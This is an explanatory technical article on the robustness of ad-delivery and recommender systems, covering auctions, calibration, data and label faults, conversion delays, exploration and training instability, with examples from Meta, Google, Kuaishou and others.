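# Technical robustness and safety of deployed recommender and ad systems

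## How an ad-delivery system works and where it can fail

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is most likely to want, such as videos, products, or posts, from a very large collection. An ad-delivery system is a recommender system that selects the ads shown on a page or in an app, sets the price each advertiser pays, bills them, and learns from what people do next. Some companies earn nearly all their revenue from advertising. It brought Meta over $113 billion in 2022, more than 97% of its revenue, according to Meta's *Improving Reliability through Data-driven Engineering and Culture Changes* (2023).

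Technical robustness and safety is one of seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented on 8 April 2019. The requirement has four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. This means an ad system should withstand manipulation, switch to a simpler component when the normal one breaks, make predictions that match what happens, and give the same results from the same inputs. Google engineers have found that training one click model twice, on identical data with identical settings, can produce two models whose measured results differ considerably. The guidelines are not binding, and although the EU AI Act restates the definition in a recital (part of the law's explanatory preamble), the legal duties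 are a separate matter.

### From request to bill

A request begins when somebody opens a page or scrolls to an ad slot. The system has a fraction of a second to choose from more ads than it can evaluate in full, so it works in stages, and the models that need the most compute run last. At Meta, the first stage, retrieval, cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, and larger ranking models choose among those (Meta, 2024). *Bidding-Aware Retrieval for Multi-Stage Consistency in Online Advertising* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba that narrow around a billion candidates to the tens of ads a person sees.

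This early cut can already remove the wrong ads. Calculating an exact bid for a billion ads on every request takes too much computation, so Alibaba's retrieval model used to run without current bids and dropped some ads that could have won the auction. The auction's records don't show these losses. When the team added bid information to retrieval and updated it within seconds of an advertiser's change, platform revenue rose by 4.32%. The package also included other improvements to the model, but the figure gives some idea of how much revenue the platform had been losing at a stage that appeared to work.

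For each ad that survives, ranking models estimate the probability that the person will click it (the predicted click rate) and, if the advertiser wants purchases or sign-ups, the probability of one of those (the predicted conversion rate). These models have grown to the size of large language models. Meta launched one on Instagram in late 2025 that scales to about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and still responds in roughly 100 milliseconds (Meta, 2026). Meta routes each request to a model of suitable complexity, so a single campaign may use predictions from several models. Its bids are consistent only if a predicted click rate of 2% corresponds to the same actual click rate in every model. Meta also trains one large foundation model, GEM, and transfers what it learns to all its other ad models (Meta, 2025). This avoids a lot of duplicated training, but an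 error in GEM can spread to every model downstream.

Next come the bids. Many advertisers do not name a price for each view or click; they set a goal, such as $20 per conversion, and autobidding software works out the bids from the predicted click and conversion rates. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives a formal version of this set-up. To compare an advertiser who pays per click with one who pays per view, the system then converts every offer to a common unit:

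expected value per thousand views = 1000 × bid per click × predicted click rate

The industry abbreviates this quantity to eCPM. When an advertiser bids per conversion, the last two terms become the bid per conversion and the predicted rate of conversions per view. Real auctions also use other factors. According to Google's *The ad auction*, Google's ranking score also includes the quality of the ad and the website, minimum thresholds, and the context of the search.

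The prediction enters the price as well as the ranking. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022), in *On the Factory Floor*, a description of Google's search-ads click model, give the example of the query "yarn for sale", for which the model might estimate a click rate of 15.3% for one shop's ad and 10.4% for another's. Suppose both shops bid $1 per click. Their ads are then worth $153 and $104 per thousand views, and the first one wins. In a second-price auction the winner pays only what it takes to match the runner-up, here $104 divided by 153 expected clicks, or 68 cents a click. Now let the model lower its estimate for the winner from 15.3% to 12%. The price rises to 87 cents, and no advertiser has touched a bid. (In a first-price auction, the other common design, the winner simply pays its own bid.)

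The steps described so far don't stop a campaign from spending its whole budget by midday. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) notes that without pacing, total spending depends entirely on auction traffic. Separate pacing software therefore slows a campaign down or speeds it up to fit its daily or lifetime budget. The system then bills the advertiser, who can choose which event to pay for. Meta's *Bidding* lists views, clicks and various other actions.

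Finally, the system logs the ads it showed and labels each record as a positive example if the person clicked and a negative one if not. Conversions can arrive days later, which makes their labels harder to get right. Google's model, in the 2022 account, trained on the log in a single pass, in chronological order, and continued as new examples arrived. Views without a click vastly outnumber views with one, so the engineers dropped a share of the non-clicks and gave the rest extra weight to compensate. A small mistake in this step can do real damage. If the true click rate is 1%, and the system keeps one in ten of the non-clicks but omits the extra weight, the model will learn a click rate of about 9%.

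Some companies now feed logged data back into their live models very quickly. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, where a generative model produces the list of ads directly and serves more than 400 million users. Updated parameters go to the live servers in real time, and a new ad enters the index within seconds. Part of the training signal comes from a second model, which estimates the value of ads that the system generated but did not necessarily show to anyone. The new system earned up to 4.2% more ad revenue than the old one in live tests, but such fast updates leave less time to catch a bad one before it reaches people. In any system that trains on its own logs, an ad that the model wrongly scores low may also never appear, and so never collect the clicks that would correct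 the score.

### What a wrong prediction costs

If a video recommender overestimates every click rate by half, the order of the videos stays the same, so the error has no effect. In an ad-delivery system, the same error affects both prices and the decision whether to show an ad at all, because both depend on the size of the predictions. Anil and colleagues point out that ad systems often leave the slot empty, a decision that requires knowing the value of an ad in absolute terms.

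Suppose an advertiser will pay $20 per conversion, and its ad produces one conversion per 1,000 views. A thousand views are therefore worth $20, but the model predicts 1.5 conversions, so the software bids $30. The next-highest bid is $25. In a second-price auction, the advertiser wins and pays $25 for one conversion, $5 more than it is worth. In a first-price auction, it would pay $30. With an accurate prediction, the software would have bid $20 and lost the auction.

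The billing method determines who bears the loss. According to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*, an advertiser who chooses to pay for conversions pays only for those delivered. In the example, the system expects 1.5 conversions and needs $25 to match the runner-up, so a second-price rule sets the price at $16.67 per conversion. Only one conversion arrives, so the platform bears the loss, collecting $16.67 for views on which another advertiser had bid $25.

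Predictions that are too low are harder to notice. If the model had predicted 0.5 per 1,000, the software would have bid $10 and lost auctions that the advertiser would have been happy to win at $15. Lost auctions don't appear on the bill, so the advertiser notices, at most, that the campaign isn't spending its budget.

One experiment suggests that correcting click predictions with recent data matters very little in practice. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) trained three click models on a public log of 40 million ad views from October 2014, corrected their predictions with data from the preceding six hours, and replayed the views through a simulated second-price auction. The corrections changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%.

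That result is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the errors were small. On the worst day in the main runs, the average prediction was about 7% too high, against 50% in the example above. In a second-price auction, a bid that is slightly too high changes the outcome only when the rival's bid falls between the true value and the inflated one, and the loss is then no larger than that gap. Halving the error therefore cuts the average loss to roughly a quarter, so small errors lose very little money. Second, the simulation drew the competing prices independently of the model, so it could not show what happens when the same model scores everyone, as it often does on a real platform. If the rival's $25 bid were also 50% too high, its views would be worth $16.67. Our advertiser would then be the rightful winner but would still pay 50% too much.

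### Calibration and log loss

Engineers need numbers for how wrong the predictions are, and two of them matter most here. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates:

calibration = observed events ÷ predicted events

A value of 1 is perfect, and a value below 1 means that the model's predictions are too high. In the worked example, the value is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67.

A calibration of 1 over all traffic can hide errors that cancel out, such as overestimates on phones and underestimates on computers. Anil and colleagues note that ordinary training usually brings the overall bias to zero but leaves biases on individual examples. Expected calibration error, a stricter measure, sorts predictions into bins by size and averages the absolute gap between predicted and observed rates across the bins. It catches errors that cancel between high and low predictions, but not those that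 cancel within a bin.

Log loss scores single predictions. For a predicted probability p and an outcome y, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, it is

log loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

and the usual figure is the average over many views. A prediction of 1% costs 4.6 if the person clicks and 0.01 if not. On average the loss is lowest when p equals the true probability, which is why click models train on it. It rewards telling likely clickers from unlikely ones as well as getting the level right, whereas a model that assigns everybody the average rate has perfect overall calibration and is useless for choosing ads.

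Neither number can replace the other. If the true click rate is 1% for every view, a model that predicts 1% has an average log loss of 0.056, and a model that predicts 2% has 0.059. The second model's loss is less than 6% higher, but every bid that depends on its prediction is twice as large. Measures of ranking quality alone are even worse at detecting this error. The standard one, AUC, is the chance that a view with a click scores higher than a view without one, so multiplying every prediction by 1.5 leaves it unchanged. Liu criticizes much published work on click models for testing ranking and log loss on randomly chosen past views, which gives little evidence of whether future probabilities will be accurate.

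### Faults and attacks, outages and silent degradation

Predictions go wrong because of faults or attacks. A fault is a failure that nobody intends, such as a broken data feed or a bug in the billing code. An attack is carried out by someone who gains from the failure and adapts to the defence. The *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, drew the same distinction and asked that robustness cover both errors (safety) and attacks (security).

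Accidental faults and deliberate fraud can look identical at first. If clicks on one website double overnight, a logging bug may be counting each click twice, or the site's owner may have bought fake clicks to earn more from advertisers. Once an engineer fixes the bug, it stays fixed, but a site owner who is blocked will try slower clicks, or clicks from other addresses, until something gets through. A check that caught last year's broken feeds will probably catch this year's, because feeds don't break in ways meant to avoid it. Last year's success against fraud is much weaker evidence that the check still works, because fraudsters have had a year to learn what it detects. False clicks from either source go into the training log and distort the predictions for honest advertisers too.

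Failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. In an outage, the service stops. One Meta incident in November 2018 kept advertisers from creating or editing ads during a peak business period, and this was obvious without a statistical test. In silent degradation, the service responds on time but with the wrong numbers. Meta argues in an undated engineering post that a recommender that is "available" but reliably inaccurate should count as unreliable. According to the post, such failures are hard to find because small drops in prediction quality look much like ordinary changes in traffic, engineers refresh models and data constantly, and the cause may be several systems upstream of the prediction that went wrong.

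Slow failures can do more damage than dramatic ones, because total damage is the rate of loss multiplied by how long it lasts. A half-hour outage loses half an hour's worth of advertising, while an error that wastes 1% of value for 30 days loses the equivalent of more than seven hours. This is consistent with Meta's 2023 account that, in the preceding years, most of the harm to advertisers had happened before the company could detect its slow failures.

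*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines a case at Microsoft Ads. The model predicted the probability that an ad is relevant to a search, judged against a fixed rubric, and the auction used this prediction in a similar way to a predicted click rate. In the two regions studied, the scores' expected calibration error was between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points when they left the model and about 8 points when they reached the auction, although the model hadn't changed. Filters had removed many of the candidates in between, and the ads that got through with a given score were relevant less often than all the ads that had started with that score. Even a perfectly calibrated score can become miscalibrated in this way whenever a later filter uses information that the score doesn't contain.

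The team left the model unchanged and fitted a correction on the ads that reach the auction. Measuring calibration only at the model's output would not have revealed the error at this point. In a 20-day live test on 5% of searches, the correction reduced that error by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. Ad coverage also fell, by 3.1% and 9.2%, mostly because irrelevant ads no longer passed the quality threshold with inflated scores. Click rates rose by 1% and 2%, and revenue did not change significantly.

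## Keeping features, labels and training data sound

At Microsoft, the scores were fairly accurate when the model produced them but became wrong before they reached the auction. Predictions can also be wrong from the start because the data behind them is faulty. A click model learns from features, which are its inputs (such as the hour of the day or how many ads the person clicked this week), and from labels, which are the outcomes it has to predict. Engineers may repair a broken feed within an hour, but if the model has already trained on the faulty data, its predictions stay wrong after the repair.

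### Missing and stale features

A feature goes missing when a feed stops, a lookup takes too long, or an item is too new to have a history. The software still has to give the model a number, often zero, so a person who clicked no ads and a person whose count never arrived look the same. If the fault affects only live traffic, predictions for those requests shift at once. If the false zeros also reach the training log, the model learns to give the feature too little weight, and this lasts for some time after the feed recovers.

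Missing values can be concentrated in one group. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early ranking stage for Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video feed, that relied on precomputed summaries of each video. A video without a summary received a fixed low score, which effectively removed it from the ranking. The stage could score 96% of videos overall but had summaries for only 10–20% of those posted in the previous 15 minutes.

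Stale values are harder to spot, because a number does arrive. For features that count recent events, Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, gives an upper limit on the age of the value:

age ≤ ingestion lag + aggregation window + scheduling delay

The ingestion lag is the time an event takes to reach the feature system. The aggregation window here is also the interval between recalculations, and the scheduling delay is the wait when the model reads the value. With a 15-second lag and a recalculation every 10 seconds, the value is 15 to 25 seconds old, plus the scheduling delay. This limit holds only if the recalculations happen. In an early version of Rajula's test pipeline, a feature updated only when a new event came in, so when activity stopped, the count froze and its age kept growing.

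Staleness can also recur on a schedule. On Instagram, each hourly release of the full model overwrote fresh video summaries with older ones, and the recommended videos were less recent at regular intervals.

### Training data that differ from live data

Training-serving skew can make a worse model look better. *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) describes a new ad-ranking model at the delivery company DoorDash. Its AUC was about 2.1% higher than the production model's on past data, but 1.8% lower when it scored live requests in the background.

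The engineers had built the training data by matching each ad view with the previous day's feature values, while most of the live values were two or three days old. The live store also never deleted old entries, so the model often received an outdated value where there should have been none. For one important feature, these outdated values made up 46% of the total. To find the cause, the team rebuilt the features for the live requests using the offline method. The new model's lead returned, at 2.05%, which ruled out a change in customers' behaviour. Training on older feature values then cut the gap between offline and live AUC from 4.3% to 0.76%, but the model still received values that should have been deleted. Only logging the live values for training would fix that problem, and it requires running a new feature live before anyone can train on it.

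Skew can also put events from after the request into the training example, which Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) call future leakage in *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale*. For example, a model that predicts clicks on a shoe ad will seem very accurate if the person's history includes the visit to the shoe shop that followed the click, but in live use that visit hasn't happened yet when the model makes its prediction.

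Filtering the history by time doesn't always prevent this. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok. A network delay holds up a user's actions 4 and 5, so the live model receives 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. If engineers later rebuild that history by the time of each action, they get 2 to 8, including 4 and 5, which the live model never had. ByteDance therefore also numbers actions in the order they arrive and leaves out any that arrived after the last one the live model received.

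The simplest protection is to save the exact features behind each live prediction and train on those. *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) reports a match of over 99% for a system that does this. But the histories ByteDance's models use grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025, and saving a full copy with every prediction costs too much. ByteDance and Meta now save only the recent part, plus a record of which older data the model used, and rebuild the rest for training. Meta has compared the rebuilt histories with full copies by using checksums, short codes that show whether two sets of data differ.

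Instagram has used the same set of video summaries for training and live ranking since late 2025. Na and colleagues measure skew as the gap between live and training normalized entropy, which is log loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average rate. The gap fell from 12.11% to 1.64% for predicting which videos later stages would select, but only from 5.24% to 3.42% for predicting reshares. Some skew remains, partly because only the live system rounds the summaries.

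### Wrong labels and late conversions

Suppose an app update starts recording a click when a finger touches an ad, where the old version waited for the finger to lift. People who scroll past now "click", and the model learns that owners of the new version are keen on ads. The fault shows as a jump in the click rate on the day of the update, on that version only. (Fraudsters also send false conversions on purpose, and filtering those out is a separate job.)

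Misattributed labels are harder to detect. If a system credits one title's views to another, the total number of views stays the same, but the model learns to show the first title too little and the second too much. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix found a fault in one title's labels. Netflix can estimate how much engagement it would lose if it removed a title and the recommender showed the next-best one instead. One title's measured performance suddenly dipped while similar titles stayed fairly stable. A general change in viewing, or a fault across the whole model, would probably have affected the similar titles too. The dip led developers to a fault that misattributed the title's positive labels. The paper doesn't give the size of the dip or the duration of the fault, so the case shows that comparing similar titles can reveal a label fault,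 but not how quickly.

Conversion labels can be wrong even when the data pipeline works correctly, because people often buy days after they click. Suppose 4% of clicks lead to a purchase within 30 days, and a quarter of those purchases happen within the first hour. A model that trains on each click after an hour, and counts every click without a purchase as a failure, will learn a conversion rate of 1%. Its bids will be a quarter of what they should be. Waiting 30 days gives correct labels, but the training data then doesn't reflect changes in the market over the past month.

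The two rates have a simple relation:

one-hour conversion rate = 30-day conversion rate × share of those conversions that arrive within an hour

One-hour data alone can't separate the two factors on the right, since 1% could be 4% × 25% or 2% × 50%. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou estimates them separately. Each click trains the conversion model once, after a short wait. Conversions train a second, small model that learns only how long they take.

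Conversion delays need a separate correction. If a campaign started yesterday, every conversion so far has arrived within a day, so buyers seem to convert faster than they do. Kuaishou's system corrects for this using the number of conversions it predicted from the clicks in each earlier period. In an eight-day live test on 10% of traffic, revenue was 1.9% higher and conversions 2.1% higher than with a model that corrected for delays in another way. Calibration improved from 1.04 to 1.01. The team could calculate these results only after the 30-day window closed.

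### Checks on the data

The easiest check is coverage, the share of requests for which a feature has a real value. The Instagram figures show why engineers need to measure it for separate groups as well as overall. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, calls this slice-level detection.

The next check is whether today's values have about the same average, spread and share of zeros as on comparable days. This catches a price feed that switches from dollars to cents, which a coverage check would miss because coverage stays at 100%. It may well miss a frozen feed, because yesterday's values look much like today's. At DoorDash, fewer than 10% of values changed from one day to the next for most features.

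To detect a frozen feed, a freshness check measures the age of each value when the model reads it. The result depends on the timing of those reads. Rajula's simulation happened to read one feature just after each recalculation, and the feature never exceeded its age limit. With real, unsynchronized clocks, it exceeded the same limit on 60% of requests.

Engineers then sample live requests and check each logged feature against its value in the training set. Last, they compare label rates by source, such as advertiser, app version or conversion tag. For conversions, they have to compare clicks of the same age, because recent clicks have had less time to convert and every recent day would otherwise look like a failure.

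In 2024 Meta described automatic guardrails that checked its ad features for coverage, distribution, freshness and consistency between training and live use. When they detected an anomaly, they kept the feature out of production. A separate system monitored labels for drift and stopped models from learning from the affected data. Meta wrote that these measures had contained its feature problems but gave no figures. The shared summaries and checksums described above came later. The summaries remove a source of skew that the guardrails could only detect.

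### What to do after an alarm

If a feature fails only in live traffic, engineers can drop it or substitute another value. Dropping it from a trained model means giving the model a constant in its place, which works best if the model was trained on examples with missing values. When a summary is missing, Instagram's new system falls back on general information, such as who posted the video. Its training includes no real cases of missing summaries, which Na and colleagues list as one reason for the remaining skew.

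When a fresh feature value isn't available, the usual substitute is the last good one. In Rajula's simulation of decisions based on five features, this kept errors at 0.4% as long as the pipeline could sometimes deliver a value within the age limit. Once the limit was too strict for any feature to meet, no new good values arrived and errors jumped to 92%. Overload had the same effect, because recalculations queued up and every value got older. Making each request wait for fresh data kept errors to 2.4% or less, but added delays of up to several seconds, which is too long for an ad request. The simulation used a simple threshold rule instead of a trained model, so its error rates don't carry over to ads. However, an ad system that substitutes old values faces the same risk and should limit how long it keeps using them.

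When the labels are suspect, the safest immediate step is to pause learning. The model can keep working from what it has already learned, but its predictions get worse over time as new ads appear that it hasn't trained on. If it has already trained on the bad data, pausing is not enough, and engineers have to restore a model snapshot from before the fault and retrain without the affected period. When conversions are delayed, that period starts before the fault, because labels for earlier impressions were still arriving when the fault began.

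### When a conversion tag fails for three days

Advertisers supply many of the labels through a conversion tag, a piece of code on their website that reports each purchase to the ad platform. When the reports stop, the platform can't easily tell a broken tag from a collapse in sales. Google therefore lets advertisers set its automated bidding system, Smart Bidding, to ignore data from a chosen period. *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (Shah, 2021) introduced these data exclusions with the example of a website that underreports conversions for three days.

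Suppose an advertiser gets 1,000 clicks a day, 2% of them lead to a purchase, and each purchase is worth a bid of $20. The right bid is 40 cents a click. Half the purchases come on the day of the click, 30% the next day and 20% the day after. The tag fails from 10 to 12 June, and 60 purchases go unreported. They belong to clicks on five different days:

| Date of click | Purchases unreported, out of 20 |
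|---|---|
| 8 June | 4 |
| 9 June | 10 |
| 10 June | 20 |
| 11 June | 16 |
| 12 June | 10 |

If the bidding software takes a plain average over the clicks of 1–14 June, it counts 220 purchases from 14,000 clicks, a rate of 1.57%, and bids 31 cents. That is 21% too low, even though the tag is working again. Software that gives recent clicks more weight would react more sharply during the failure.

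Excluding only 10–12 June, the days of the failure, still leaves 14 purchases missing from the clicks of 8 and 9 June, and the bid is 37 cents. Excluding 8–12 June restores it to 40 cents. This is why Google's *About data exclusions* tells advertisers to extend the exclusion back by the usual conversion delay and cover at least 90% of the affected clicks. It advises them to do this as soon as they notice the fault, or in advance if they know the website will be down.

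The correction leaves less data to learn from. The five excluded days include 40 purchases that the tag did report, and the estimate now uses 180 purchases instead of the 280 it should have had, which raises its typical random error from about 6% to 7.5%. The loss is much greater for a small advertiser or a fault that lasted for weeks, which helps explain Google's warning against frequent or long exclusions.

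An exclusion also can't recover the auctions the advertiser lost while its bids were too low. Bids and spending may still drop briefly after the advertiser applies it. Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* suggests temporarily lowering the target return on ad spend, then restoring it to avoid overspending. If a week or more of clicks is affected, the fluctuations may last one or two conversion cycles. The exclusion doesn't add the missing purchases to the advertiser's reports either. The advertiser can upload them at least five days later, for reporting only, and should leave the exclusion in place.

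### Learning only from what the system chose to show

Even flawless logs contain only the items that the system selected. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *When Category Means Move*, using Kuaishou data from 2022, when the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one from a fixed pool. For the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, people watched on average 34% of a video's length when the system had selected it and 13% when it appeared at random. The system shows each video mostly to people who are likely to watch it, so its logs contain little evidence of how other people would respond.

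Ad systems can create a similar loop within a single campaign. Some bidding software raises a bid when the predicted conversion rate is above the campaign's average and lowers it when the rate is below. Suppose half the available clicks have a predicted rate of 1% and half have 3%, for a true average of 2%. With a base bid of $1, the software bids 50 cents for the first group and $1.50 for the second. If it wins 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, the average among the clicks it won is 2.5%. If the software then uses 2.5% as the campaign's average, its bids fall to 40 cents and $1.20, it wins even fewer of the 1% clicks, and the average rises again. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes this loop and warns that it is hard to design a reliable correction using only logs of won auctions. Averaging over every auction the campaign entered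 avoids the problem.

The loop also distorts tests of new models. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) found that at the games platform Roblox, a new model tested on a small share of traffic has to work with data that the current model has shaped. Such a test often favours the current model, so the company may reject a better one.

The main remedy is random exploration, in which the system sometimes makes a random choice and records how likely that choice was. Analysts can then give more weight to rare choices, so that a view with a 1% chance of appearing counts as 100. This corrects for the system's preferences, but a few heavily weighted views can swing the result. At Netflix, Guo and colleagues limit the most extreme probabilities and require at least 100 observations for each row of titles on the homepage. Their estimates accounted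 for 82% of the variation in the results of 11 live tests in which Netflix removed rows. Zhang and colleagues used random views from the last nine days of April 2022 to correct the system's own figures for the following eight days. Correcting each video category separately left an average error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a single correction across all categories.

In the Kuaishou figures, a random view produced about 40% as much watching as a chosen one, so making 1% of views random would reduce total watching by roughly 0.6%. The loss may be different for ads, and an advertiser who pays per view would bear part of it unless the platform compensated them.

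The benefit of exploration is easier to miss than its cost. If exploration in one group of users uncovers a good new video, the recommender soon shows it to the other group too, so an ordinary comparison of the two groups shows no difference. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) solved this by dividing the content as well as the users, so that each group's discoveries stayed within it. In its experiments, exploration enlarged the range of content the system could recommend, which the paper linked to better long-term user experience.

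Holdout traffic, a small share of requests that an older, fixed model still serves, gives a steadier comparison. If click rates fall in both groups, the market has probably changed, whereas a fall only under the current model suggests a problem with that model or its recent training data. When the current model earns 4% more than the old one, a 5% holdout costs about 0.2% of revenue. A holdout won't reveal a broken data feed that supplies both models, since both get worse together.

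## Training and releasing a model without breaking the service

Training can go wrong even with good data, and a model that trained well can still break the service when it replaces the old one. An ad-delivery system runs both risks all the time because its models train continuously and keep producing new snapshots. Large platforms also have many models to maintain. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Ramazanli, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta had hundreds of ad models running at any given time.

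### How training diverges

A model learns in small steps. After each batch of examples, the training software calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η × ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

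A learning rate that works on one day's data can fail on the next day's. For example, a model with a single parameter θ and a loss of ½cθ² has its lowest loss at θ = 0. The gradient is cθ, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 5, θ halves at every step. If the data changes so that c becomes 30, each step multiplies θ by −2, which overshoots zero and lands twice as far away on the other side. After ten steps, θ is about a thousand times further from zero and the loss is about a million times larger.

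*Understanding and Mitigating Training Instability in Large-Scale Recommender Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain of events in Google's short-video recommenders. A sudden shift in the data, or too large an increase in the model's size, produces huge gradients. These cause huge changes to the weights, the parameters that multiply values inside the model. The inflated weights produce extreme outputs, and the loss rises sharply, sometimes to infinity or to NaN ("not a number"), the result of a calculation with no valid answer. Either a broken data feed or a real change in users' behaviour can start this chain.

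Engineers can intervene at each stage. To control the gradient, they transform it before the update:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η × f(∇L(θ(t)))

The usual way to limit large gradients is clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit and keeps its direction. But a real change in the market, such as the first hours of a big sale, also produces large gradients, so a tight limit makes the model slow to adapt. Normalization layers make extreme gradients less common by rescaling the values inside the model to a standard size.

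The software can force the weights back into a permitted range after each update. It can also clip the activations, the values that each layer passes to the next.

The last remedy changes the loss itself. A model that predicts a quantity, such as watch time, usually trains on squared error, so an error of 10 costs 100. Huber loss grows more slowly once the error e passes a threshold δ:

Huber loss = ½e² if |e| ≤ δ, otherwise δ × (|e| − ½δ)

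With δ = 1, an error of 10 gives a Huber loss of 9.5. The size of the Huber gradient never exceeds 1, while the gradient of the squared error is 20 here and keeps growing with the error. Click models need Huber loss less because the gradient of log loss at the model's final output, before conversion to a probability, is p − y, which can't exceed 1 in size.

### Google's comparison of the remedies

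Li and colleagues tested these remedies on a large short-video recommender. The baseline used Adam, a standard method for choosing the size of each update, with no special protection. The first version added gradient clipping, normalization and a smoother activation function (the formula each layer applies to its values). The second clipped activations, the third used Huber loss for some tasks, and the fourth combined all of these changes. The table shows each version's change from the baseline. AUC measures ranking quality on two yes-or-no predictions. RMSE measures the typical size of the error on a numerical prediction, so lower is better.

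| Version | Gradient size | Training loss | AUC, task 1 | AUC, task 2 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient control | −63.7% | −3.6% | +0.05% | +0.19% | −0.13% |
| Activation clipping | −19.6% | −7.2% | +0.03% | +0.06% | −0.09% |
| Huber loss | −66.7% | −62.5% | +0.21% | +0.38% | +0.16% |
| All combined | −83.6% | −64.8% | +0.25% | +0.38% | −0.03% |

The 64.8% fall in loss overstates the improvement, because Huber loss gives a lower number than squared error for the same large mistake. The total would have fallen even if no prediction had improved. AUC and RMSE, which are the same measures in every row, improved only slightly. Huber loss alone made the numerical prediction a little worse, probably because it gives large errors less weight than RMSE does.

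The stress tests are better evidence that the combination prevents divergence. The team raised the learning rate fivefold or used model designs known to be unstable. The baseline models consistently diverged, and the protected ones finished training. The protected models also triggered their internal clipping 20 to 70 times less than the baselines did near the point of failure. (Under normal conditions the paper reports a reduction of more than 28,000-fold, but this compares healthy models with ones that had already diverged.)

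Li and colleagues acknowledge that their aggregated data can't show that in each case gradients explode first, then weights, then loss. The Huber result suggests that the loss also affects the gradients, since a change to the loss cut them by two thirds. The order matters less to an engineer using the combined version, which doesn't depend on knowing which part fails first, but it would matter for an early-warning system that monitored only the gradients.

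Lower-precision arithmetic can also cause instability. On the newest chips, calculations with 8-bit numbers run up to twice as fast as with 16-bit numbers, but 8-bit numbers are much less precise. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that click and conversion predictions are highly sensitive to reduced precision. One of Meta's remedies is stochastic rounding. If a format can store 1 and 1.125 but nothing in between, ordinary rounding always turns 1.01 into 1, and small errors in the same direction add up. Stochastic rounding turns 1.01 into 1.125 in 8% of cases and into 1 in the rest, so the average is correct. Meta also keeps higher precision for the most sensitive parts of the model, such as its later layers.

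### Why two identical training runs give different models

Even a stable run doesn't lead to one definite model. The Google search-ads team whose click models differed after identical training measured the disagreement on individual ads:

prediction difference = average of |p₁ − p₂| ÷ ((p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2)

If one copy of a model predicts a click rate of 2.2% and another predicts 1.8%, they differ by 20% of their average. In 2022, Anil and colleagues found average differences as high as that in deep models. Since predictions are used to set prices, what an advertiser pays can depend on which copy goes live.

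Copies of the same model start from different random values, and their training runs on many processors that finish in an unpredictable order. This changes the order in which numbers are added, which affects the result because computers round after each addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. Small differences early in training can grow until the copies settle on different solutions that are equally accurate on average, so log loss doesn't reveal the differences between them. After release the copies drift further apart, because the ads each one selects become part of its next training data.

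Variation between training runs makes tests of new designs less reliable. If a new design beats the old one by 0.1%, but retraining the old design can shift its result by 0.15%, the improvement may be luck. Anil and colleagues warn that such gains can disappear when engineers retrain the model and put it into production. Training several copies of each design would show whether the gap between designs is larger than the spread among copies, but this cost too much at Google's scale. The team instead used the prediction difference, which needs only one extra copy. It measures how much a design's predictions vary between runs, but not whether the design is better than another.

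Averaging three copies reduced the difference from 17% to 12%, and training the copies to differ from one another reduced it to 10%. But three copies are harder to maintain than one, and changing the activation function worked better. ReLU, the common choice, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which creates a sharp corner at zero. Fitting a single model with SmeLU, which rounds off that corner, brought the difference below 10% and improved accuracy by 0.1%. Li and colleagues used SmeLU four years later as one of their gradient controls.

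Two models can also make the same predictions on past data but behave differently when live. In an example from Anil and colleagues, one model has learned that a high position on the page causes clicks, and another that relevance does. Past data rarely distinguishes the two, because relevant ads usually appear near the top. The first model will underestimate clicks on a relevant ad lower down the page and show fewer ads. Google therefore added a training term that pushes the average prediction towards the observed rate on unusual placements, such as popular ads at the bottom of the page. This reduced the difference in ads per search between retrained models by 85%, but raised the loss by 0.03%.

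### Silent hardware errors

Hardware can also produce wrong results without reporting an error. Meta (2025) put the rate of these silent errors at about one fault per thousand devices, while random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays had historically fallen to about one per million. GEM, Meta's foundation model for ads, trains on several thousand graphics processors, and at Meta's rate a cluster of 4,000 would have about four silent faults.

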